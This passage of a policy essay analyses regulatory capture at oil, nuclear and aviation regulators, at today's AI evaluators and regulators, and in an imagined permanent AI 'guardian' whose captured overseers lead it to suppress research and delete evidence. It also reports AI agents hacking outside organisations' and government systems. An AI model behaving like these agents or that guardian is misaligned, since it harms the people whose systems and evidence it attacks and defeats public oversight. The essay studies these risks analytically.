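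They give a similar warning about a famous letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as evidence that capture happened. The Lake Charles inspector's email is better evidence because an official wrote it about his own conduct. But he wrote it in a joking exchange with an acquaintance, and investigators did not identify a violation that he had ignored.

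Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, an agency is captured if policy shifts away from the public interest and the industry intended and helped to cause that shift. The public interest is reasonably clear in all three cases, since people wanted oil, electricity and air travel without a catastrophe. It is harder to show that policy moved toward the industry and that the industry was responsible.

| Agency | Did policy move toward the industry? | Did the industry cause the shift? |
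|---|---|---|
| Minerals Management Service | Probably. Oversight did not keep up with deepwater drilling, though Congress wanted more drilling | Companies resisted stricter oversight and gave gifts, but the Inspector General's reports do not connect the gifts to the blowout |
| NISA | Yes. It left TEPCO free to ignore a known tsunami risk | Probably in part. The companies fought new rules, but the ministry also promoted nuclear power |
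| FAA | Yes, in approving MCAS. Delegation itself was legal | Boeing withheld information and asked managers to overrule experts |

NISA comes closest to meeting the standard, because the Diet's commission identified a known danger, a regulator that did not act, and a company that worked to prevent new rules. The case is weakest on causation, because the commission could not show what NISA would have done if TEPCO had stayed silent. The commission's remarks about Japanese culture suggest that NISA might not have done much more.

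In the FAA case, the evidence of intent is stronger than the evidence of repetition. If Boeing had only concealed one test of one system, it would have deceived the FAA without capturing it. The cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts suggest a pattern, but a complete record would also include the times managers refused Boeing's requests.

Few agencies would pass this test. Carpenter and Moss doubt that anyone has fully proved the charge even against the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the nearest American example. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* contends that scholars have never found an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definition depends on a judgment about the public interest. If citizens had to prove a company's intent before they could replace a guardian's overseer, they would usually be too late. It makes more sense to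 require strong proof before calling an agency captured but much weaker evidence before tightening its rules on gifts.

Even if capture occurred, a further calculation decides how bad it was. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, call capture strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

*B* stands for the benefits of the regulation, *K* for its costs, and *C* for what capture takes away. *η* is the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. If *η* is zero and the regulation has $10 billion in benefits and $1 billion in costs, capture is strong only when it takes away more than $9 billion.

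For a safety agency, *B* consists largely of accidents that never happened, so nobody can measure it directly. The inspectors who failed to prevent Deepwater Horizon may have prevented several smaller blowouts, and the FAA oversaw a long period of very safe flying before the 737 MAX crashes. After a disaster, critics still tend to assume that the agency was worthless. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and find little credible evidence of it.

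### Carrigan's rival account of the oil regulator

After the spill, many people blamed the structure of the Minerals Management Service, arguing that an agency that collected money from drilling would not want to restrict it. Salazar split up the agency for this reason. Carrigan doubts that revenue collection did much harm to safety, and he thinks accusations of capture have drawn attention away from the politicians who told the agency what to do.

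Until 1982, the US Geological Survey, a scientific body, collected federal oil and gas royalties, and did it so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. Officials created the Minerals Management Service to fix this and gave it a separate revenue division, based mostly in Colorado, while its safety staff worked mostly near the Gulf of Mexico. The two divisions were so separate that they had trouble sharing production data. Most of the gifts, parties and affairs that made the agency notorious involved the revenue division, which did not inspect rigs.

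Carrigan also found that members of Congress focused on revenue at hearings and gave little attention to safety. The agency could not enlarge its budget by approving more wells, because Congress fixed in advance how much of its collections the agency could keep, and set that amount well below what the relevant charge brought in. Critics had complained that keeping part of the money gave the agency a reason to encourage drilling.

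The agency did combine leasing and safety in one division, and Carrigan accepts that these two goals could conflict. Before 1982, separate agencies had handled the two tasks and coordinated poorly, which made it easier for companies to remove oil without reporting it. Combining them helped to solve that problem. But combining them does not explain why safety lost out, since the staff could just as well have neglected leasing.

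Carrigan attributes this to politics. From the mid-1990s, presidents of both parties and Congress pressed for more offshore drilling, and a White House programme rewarded agencies that cooperated with the firms they regulated. A 2006 law opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been closed to drilling. Polls showed growing support for economic development over environmental protection. Shortly before the spill, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". An agency that slowed drilling would have had to defy Congress, the president and much of the public.

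*Why Agencies Fail*, an essay by a political blogger, similarly argues that the agency sped up BP's permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. The essay bases this on an interview with Chris Oynes, who had run the agency's Gulf office.

This account weakens the charge of capture, particularly if the statute defines the public interest, as Carpenter has suggested. Inspectors who helped companies drill more were carrying out the law. Moss and Carpenter accept much of Carrigan's argument. They write that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators also pushed it in the industry's direction and had given it goals that might conflict.

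There are good replies to Carrigan, however. The oil industry lobbied Congress too, so the political pressure on the agency could have come from the industry's capture of Congress. Carrigan shows that politicians and the public wanted more drilling, but he cannot easily separate what they would have wanted anyway from what the industry persuaded them to want. People who supported drilling for cheap petrol presumably also expected someone to make sure the wells were safe. The worst scandals came from the revenue division, but the employees who accepted fishing trips in Lake Charles were safety inspectors.

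His argument is more persuasive about the remedy. If Congress and the president wanted more drilling, a separate safety agency would have come under the same pressure. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan told a seminar that splitting the agency would probably do little to reduce the risk of another spill and might make it harder for the new offices to work together.

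The overseers of a guardian might become too permissive for the same reason. After a few decades without a catastrophe, voters could resent the guardian's restrictions on cheap energy or new medicines, and governments could press the overseers to relax them. The companies that profited might have had to do very little to bring this about. An overseer who approved a dangerous technology under this pressure would be responding to the public, and rules against gifts or industry jobs would not stop her.

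### Disasters and the agencies nobody investigates

These three agencies are well known because they failed. After each disaster, investigators read thousands of documents and interviewed the people responsible. Nobody examines an agency so closely when nothing has gone wrong, so it is hard to know whether officials at other agencies also take gifts, defer to companies or let them check their own work.

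Suppose that at 60 of 100 safety agencies, the inspectors are close friends with the people they inspect. If friendship has no effect on safety and five of the 100 agencies suffer disasters through bad luck, on average three of those five will be agencies with close friendships. Official inquiries into those three will describe hunting trips and shared childhoods, and newspapers will conclude that friendship caused the accidents. To see the mistake, readers would have to know about the other 57 agencies with close friendships, which had no disaster.

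If all five disasters had happened at friendly agencies, that would be more suspicious, but it would still occur by chance about one time in fourteen. Rare disasters are too few to show much about what causes them. For the same reason, a government that copies the methods of an agency with no disasters may be copying one that was only lucky.

Carrigan partly avoids this problem because he also used the White House budget office's ratings of a broad range of federal programmes, most of which had not been involved in a famous disaster. Regulators with other tasks as well did worse on average than regulators with a single purpose. This supports the critics who blamed the oil agency's mixed duties, although Carrigan thinks the reason may be that such agencies' work is harder to coordinate. The ratings measured whether programmes met their goals, so they do not show how many agencies were captured.

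Capture can also go unnoticed when no disaster happens. The Lake Charles investigation began with an anonymous letter in 2008, and the Inspector General's staff had finished their report by the end of March 2010, before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. They gave the agency the usual 90 days to respond, but the acting Inspector General released the report early because of the spill. Without the spill, a report that inspectors had accepted football tickets would probably have attracted little attention outside Louisiana.

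Researchers can learn more by studying ordinary decisions than by waiting for accidents. They could compare how often inspectors record violations at companies run by their friends and at other companies, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann compared patent examiners' treatment of different law firms. Outsiders could not wait for a disaster to expose a guardian's captured overseers, because the disasters a guardian exists to prevent might leave nobody to investigate. They could study the overseers' ordinary decisions instead, but only if the overseers made many similar decisions and let outsiders see them.

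## Are the people who oversee AI companies today being captured?

No guardian exists, but some people already try to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI systems. This is the closest current example, though it is limited evidence about a guardian because today's systems are far weaker and their overseers have very little authority. In the United States, a small federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models that companies choose to submit. Private evaluators, most of them nonprofits, test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Some states have passed AI laws, but Congress has struggled to agree on any broad ones.

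Both sides of the argument over AI safety accuse the companies of capture, but they mean opposite things. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar, says the leading companies promote safety rules to hold back competitors. That is the kind of capture Stigler described. Other critics say the companies have blocked binding rules altogether, which is closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture.

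### What policy experts described in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, but to nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Their final list has 15 channels. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel, where the paper reports that number.

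| Channel | Interviews | Remedies that Wei and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners | 13 | Disclosure rules and stronger civil society groups |
| Procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee | 1 | None yet |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Disclosure rules and stronger civil society groups |
| Private threats | 0 | None, since they think threats matter less in the US |
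| Revolving door | Not reported | Stricter ethics reviews, AI training for ethics offices, better pay and careers for regulators |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Earlier access for outsiders, help for consumers to take part, and reporting rules that let officials check what companies tell them |
| Information management, meaning selective disclosure | 9 | The same as for agenda-setting |
| Information overload | 1 | The same as for agenda-setting |
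| Shared group identity, relationships and status | 7 for status | Few; many interviewees thought targeted measures would not work |
| Academic capture | 10 | Independent funding, careers outside industry, and access to computing power and data |
| Capture of private regulators, such as auditors | Not reported | Funding independent of industry |
| Public relations and media capture | Not reported | Disclosure rules and stronger civil society groups |

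Interviewees brought up agenda-setting most often because companies could influence what officials thought the problem was. The interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Companies had also published their own safety policies, which lawmakers might copy. One expert complained that companies like to argue over technical details because they have most of the statistics.

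Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of them doubted that regulatory barriers matter much when training a model costs a billion dollars.

These are opinions from a small, non-random sample of experts, interviewed when no general-purpose AI rules were in force. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, and their disagreement about what the public interest requires makes Carpenter and Moss's standard hard to apply.

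### Signs of capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion and say policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025.

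Two people read each article separately and then discussed their disagreements. They ended up with 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most common excuse for these practices, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent.

The total depends heavily on the readers' judgment. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. The total also depends on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Researchers who worry about capture tend to share articles about it, so the Reuters figures are a better guide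 to ordinary coverage. Reuters could still have missed a lot, since reporters rarely have access to companies' private meetings.

The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes hyping a technology, playing the victim and disregarding existing laws. A company that trains its model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but it has not captured the copyright office unless it also got officials to ignore it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure how much capture occurs or show that any of these practices changed a regulation.

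Some of their findings are more relevant to capture. They identified ten prominent moves between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these, an official still owned part of a company while in office. Such an official has a financial reason to favour the company even if no one lobbies him.

### What companies put in writing

A company might also win by supplying the information officials rely on. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and anyone can read most of those comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664, then used a language model to extract the sources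 each comment cited.

Businesses cited less in their comments than any other kind of organisation, which suggests that they were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources roughly three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

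Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Of the 779 organisations that submitted comments, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

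Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their conclusion doesn't cover other channels, or comments combined with other channels. A company can still overwhelm outsiders, as Wagner feared, with eighty pages about its own engineering that cite nobody. It can also present its evidence at a private meeting.

The study could not test whether any comment changed an official's mind, partly because many of the proposals never became rules. An agency citing a comment is also poor evidence that the comment influenced it. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules that found agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite a powerful company's objection mainly so they can defend rejecting it in court.

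### Hires, donations and state laws

Critics often point to the people whom AI companies hire. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*, relaying a report by Axios, describes three people whom OpenAI appointed in 2026 to work on state policy:

- Jessica Schumer was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later ran Amazon's public policy in New York. She is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate.
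- Caulder Harvill-Childs worked with the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives and handled public policy at Meta.
- Thomas MacLellan worked at the National Governors Association and several cybersecurity companies.

Judging by their careers, none of the three had regulated OpenAI, so the company was probably not rewarding them for past leniency. It more likely wants their contacts and knowledge of state politics. The study of former Senate aides suggests that such contacts are worth a lot.

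Wei and colleagues' interviewees described two more suggestive cases. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer left for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though Microsoft was one of the largest companies in the field and might have got its second seat anyway. Cédric O, a former high-ranking French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the European Union's AI Act.

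The Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence, has tracked former Biden administration officials who moved into the AI industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) keeps a running list. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that such hires help the industry win both lax regulation and lucrative contracts. This is plausible, but a list of jobs cannot show how officials behaved before they left government. Researchers would need the kind of comparison Tabakovic and Wollmann made for patent examiners.

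It is also hard to tell whether campaign money changes how politicians vote. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". A politician who receives such money and then votes against regulation may have changed his vote to get it, or donors may have chosen him because they already knew how he would vote.

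Money can also influence politicians who never receive it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those it considered hostile to technology. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Donation records would not show that a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent.

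At the state level, the companies have had actual laws to influence. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls its strategy "reverse federalism". The company encourages large states to adopt similar rules, hoping these will become a national standard without Congress. Mint reports that OpenAI has already helped shape AI transparency laws in California and New York. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

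A company that helps to write a law may correct technical mistakes or remove the parts that would cost the company money. One way to find out which is to compare successive drafts with what the company asked for. Birhane and colleagues cite critics of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the industry took part in drafting. The critics say that each version was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. If they are right, policy moved in the industry's direction. But the president of the European Commission was also calling for deregulation, and we cannot tell from the drafts how much of the change was due to companies.

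### Do safety rules protect the leading firms?

In October 2025 Sacks made his best-known accusation, that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In August 2026 he criticised a proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), he argued that the new body would really be a government agency that tested and approved every model before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would help China and become "pure regulatory capture".

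Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, explains how the leading companies might gain from audits. An audit costs a large company and a small one about the same, so it takes a larger share of the small one's revenue. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion, but half at a start-up with $20 million. The column also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for audits but did not mention product liability, which would cost a company more if its products did more damage.

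Whether this would protect the leaders depends on which companies the law covers. If it applied only to those that spend at least $1 billion on training a model, the audit would add at most 1 per cent to that cost, and the start-up would pay nothing. Townhall identifies Meta as the competitor with most to lose, but also says that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an auditor. An approval system might still hurt Meta, which has released models that anyone can download, because a cautious regulator might refuse to approve a model that nobody could later withdraw.

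The legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies provoke fear, frightened legislatures pass laws aimed at those technologies, and the largest companies then shape the laws. He would rather rely on old, general rules about fraud, contracts and liability for harm, because companies find it harder to bend rules that apply to everyone. His argument draws on Stigler and Olson, so it faces the usual reply that industries often oppose new regulation and lose. Liability also works mainly by making a company pay after it has caused harm, which is a reasonable way to deal with a defective chatbot but a poor way to deal with a pandemic.

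Harrison Rolfes, a financial analyst at PitchBook, offers a different theory in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He says the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest investment before they sell shares to the public. If investors choose Anthropic because it seems careful, smaller companies will find it harder to raise money. That could harm competition, but it would be successful marketing rather than regulatory capture, because no official has to do anything.

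The companies reply that they have been consistent. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. Albergotti, who has spent years listening to corporate claims, thinks that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe their warnings. That counts against the accusation of fear-mongering but does not rule out capture, since people can sincerely support a rule that also makes them rich.

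Amodei has also answered critics with a list of decisions that he says hurt Anthropic. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list includes delaying a powerful model, filtering out biological information very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei remarked that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. He has a point, because if caution counts as evidence of a scheme both when it hurts the company and when it helps, nothing the company does could be evidence against a scheme.

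Another, simpler weakness in Sacks's charge is that the agency he fears does not exist, so nobody can yet say that it serves Anthropic, only that it might. Wei and colleagues also observe that companies sometimes make accusations of capture to serve their own interests. Sacks invests in technology companies for a living and has advised the president on AI, so one could question his motives too.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

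In September 2026, Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the major companies slow down together. To prove they were doing so, they would give outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". He named METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, as an example of such an evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same arrangement within a day.

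Sacks responded that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a version of this claim by Kevin Bass, a Substack author, which Protos had not verified. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife moved shares in the company into a nonprofit, and Bass says these shares help fund the philanthropic organisations that support METR.

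Parts of this are disputed. Moskovitz says his foundation owns all of the shares and he does not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to his organisation. The latest tax filing of Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, does not mention Anthropic, but it does not itemise private investments. METR says it refuses money from Anthropic or any other AI company, although the companies give it free access to their models for testing.

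Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a favourable safety report raised Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, a stake of that size would gain $77 million. METR recently announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on people who profit when the company does well, though this does not mean that anyone has asked METR for a favourable report. Wei and colleagues' remedy for captured auditors is funding independent of industry, and that funding would have to be independent of the industry's shareholders as well.

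Personal relationships are harder to avoid in such a small field. A hostile article in The Blaze, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), reports that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei. Amodei's sister, also a co-founder of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. These ties fit the conditions Kwak describes for cultural capture. But people who understand advanced AI well enough to test it have often worked with those who build it, and an evaluator with no such connections might miss more problems.

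The most important question is whether METR's findings favour Anthropic, and there is little evidence so far. METR agreed to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. According to thezvi, it also questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Readers could take this as a sign of either favouritism or independence. A better test, borrowed from research on credit analysts, is whether METR rates Anthropic's models as safer than other evaluators do but agrees with them about OpenAI's. That pattern would be a real reason to suspect favouritism.

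An evaluator also depends on the company it evaluates for access. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies had not asked for more oversight from the government office equipped to provide it. They had promised to set their own terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator with its own interest in who gets this work. Transluce's record is somewhat reassuring, though, because it has worked with OpenAI and still revealed that the company's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

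A company can also limit what evaluators learn without influencing the evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is completing contracts with outside assessors. If the two employees are right, an evaluator could be completely independent and work inside the company, and still find employees unwilling to talk.

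The White House has left most of these questions to the companies. In late September, Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reports that he also praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let the companies police themselves. Nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they may see, or who they will report to. These details could determine how useful the evaluators are, since a field experiment in India found that changing who chose and paid auditors changed what they reported.

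### Have the companies kept binding rules away?

Some critics see the accord itself as a sign of capture. According to CNBC, they complain that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thinks the companies' talk of danger is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says it diverts attention from risks that already exist, such as the military use of AI.

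The most concrete evidence is a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to thezvi, the bill had some good provisions but would have overridden much of state law, and it seemed to make blocking a company's model very hard for the federal government. Thezvi thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, asked how a company that campaigned for safety could propose this. In a long reply, Amodei listed Anthropic's good deeds, including California's SB 53.

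The draft fits this charge better than it fits Sacks's. A company that wanted protection from rivals would have little reason to make it harder for the government to block models, since that would help its rivals too. But companies have legitimate reasons to prefer one national law to fifty state laws, and Congress has not adopted the proposal, so it has not changed policy.

An actual policy is easier to identify here than in Sacks's case, because the federal government has declined to impose binding rules. But it is difficult to show that the companies caused this. Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and AI has driven much of the recent growth in the American economy. He has also struck deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success. A president with these views might have refused to regulate even if no company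 had asked him to, just as Carrigan thinks politicians wanted more offshore drilling for their own reasons.

The companies also want different things. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI say somebody independent should test advanced models before release. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump that there was too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose their own pace. If federal policy follows the industry's wishes, it follows Huang's more closely than those of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei.

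A stronger case would need evidence that officials changed a decision because a company intervened, for example that they dropped a draft rule after a private meeting and would otherwise have kept it. Such evidence is scarce partly because American officials have made few binding decisions about AI. If CAISI published its test results in a consistent form, researchers could check whether it was gentler with companies that had hired its former staff.

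## What changes when the overseers direct a permanent guardian?

Outside authorities closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American oil regulator and Japan's nuclear regulator, though critics still argue over whether industries had captured them. A guardian's overseers might have nobody above them. If the guardian is also permanent, an interest group can keep trying to win the overseers over indefinitely.

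*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

### A vaccine exemption that nobody can repeal

The following path is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the guardian forbids laboratories to keep live samples of the deadliest viruses.

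1. A consortium of vaccine makers asks to keep its samples, because it cannot test vaccines without them. The overseers agree, as most people would. The consortium may now do something that newcomers may not, much like the trucking firms that already held federal certificates.
2. The consortium says its methods are trade secrets. The overseers let its own staff sort experiments into routine and risky ones, and they tell the guardian to examine only the risky ones. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees in a similar way.
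3. After twenty years, almost everyone who has handled a live virus has worked for the consortium. When an overseer retires, governments want an expert and appoint one of these people. At Lake Charles, nearly all the inspectors had come from oil companies.
4. The new overseer sincerely fears that terrorists will copy the consortium's methods. She persuades her colleagues to add "disclosure of protective research" to the annex that tells the guardian what counts as a threat. This is agenda-setting, the channel that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often.
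5. A small company abroad develops a vaccine that needs no live virus, and plans to publish data showing that it is safer than the consortium's. The guardian treats the data as a disclosure and stops publication. The Civil Aeronautics Board also protected established firms, by admitting no new long-distance airline.
6. Former employees of the small company collect documents to show what happened. The documents fall under the new definition too, so the guardian deletes them. The overseers then persuade governments to let them choose their own successors, in order to keep politics out of safety.

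The first five steps resemble events at real agencies, although the evidence for the fourth comes from interviews, not records of decisions. The sixth has no precedent among the agencies discussed so far. None of those agencies could destroy the evidence against it worldwide, and none appointed its own leaders.

A story with six steps is also less likely than any one of its steps. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would happen one time in 64. At 80 per cent per step, it would happen about one time in four. Neither figure measures the total risk of capture, because an interest group could take many other routes.

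The story also leaves out the people who would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises recent scenarios in which AI gradually weakens human control for the same omission. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. In history, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and trends sometimes reverse. The small company's government might protest at step five, and patients who wanted the safer vaccine might join it, though they could still lose, as the American truckers did despite their powerful lobby.

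This is a good reason to think the public could often undo capture in its early stages. It is a weaker reason at step six, when the guardian can stop opponents from publishing their evidence. They also might not notice that time was running out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) studies a different question, whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later want to. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when they reach a "point of no return". In the vaccine story, the last good opportunity was probably the change to the annex, which looked like a technical amendment.

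### How the risk adds up

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked whether advanced AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years. One of their arguments is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably end up in one if it lasts long enough. If *p* is the yearly chance of irreversible capture, the chance that it has happened within *t* years is

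1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

Suppose *p* is 0.5 per cent. Nobody has measured *p*, so this figure only illustrates how a small risk grows. The cumulative risk reaches about 39 per cent after 100 years and 92 per cent after 500. It would be 63 per cent for a guardian that retired after 200 years, as Goertzel wanted his nanny to do, and just under 10 per cent for one that retired after 20.

The result is very different if people can undo capture. Suppose capture has the same 0.5 per cent chance of beginning each year, but the public then has a 5 per cent chance each year of ending it. On average, the overseers stay free of capture for 200 years at a time, and each period of capture lasts 20 years. In the long run, an interest group controls them for 20 years out of every 220, or about 9 per cent of the time, and that share does not grow. If each period of capture lasted 40 years, as long as the Civil Aeronautics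 Board regulated the airlines before Congress deregulated them, the share would be about 17 per cent.

The vaccine story falls between these cases, since capture is reversible at first and becomes permanent later. The last two rows of this table cover that possibility, under the assumption that capture has a 0.5 per cent chance of beginning each year and that captured overseers then have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of making their position permanent.

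| Assumption | Chance of permanent capture within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.5% chance every year | 39% | 92% |
| Either 0.1% or 0.9% every year, each equally likely to be the true figure | 35% | 69% |
| 0.5% in the first year, then falling by a fiftieth each year | 20% | 22% |
| Reversible at first, with a 5% yearly chance of ending it | 3% | 18% |
| Reversible at first, with a 1% yearly chance of ending it | 7% | 45% |

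Permanent capture within 500 years is more than twice as likely in the last row as in the row above it, even though interest groups try no harder. This is because the public takes longer to remove captured overseers.

All of these calculations are simplified. The first assumes that the odds are the same every year, whatever happened before, but the early decades might be the most dangerous because nobody would have tested the rules. If the overseers learned from their mistakes quickly enough, the total would level off, as it does in the third row. The danger could also grow over time as the founders died and the public lost interest.

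Uncertainty about the rate by itself lowers the long-run total, as the second row shows. If a guardian's overseers had stayed honest for 300 years, the true risk for that guardian was probably low.

Capture does not happen all at once, either. The consortium might control only virus policy. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could at first invest just enough in stability to survive a few decades, and later enough to survive a few centuries. There might then be no single year in which capture became irreversible.

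The closest published estimates are much lower, and they concern something worse than capture. In a 2008 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005 per cent a year, a hundredth of the figure used above, or 2.5 per cent over 500 years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower still.

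These estimates allow for a world government never appearing, whereas the calculations here assume that a guardian already exists. A captured committee would also be easier to overlook than a totalitarian state. Still, the gap is a good reason not to read 92 per cent as a prediction. Caplan thought that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism.

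### How earlier regimes ended

In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991. If such regimes always collapse, Caplan wrote, they probably do not belong on a list of global catastrophic risks. Whether they were short-lived by nature depends partly on what brought them down. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes.

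A guardian could remove some of these causes. A worldwide authority would have no foreign enemy to go to war with and no prosperous neighbour to embarrass it. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

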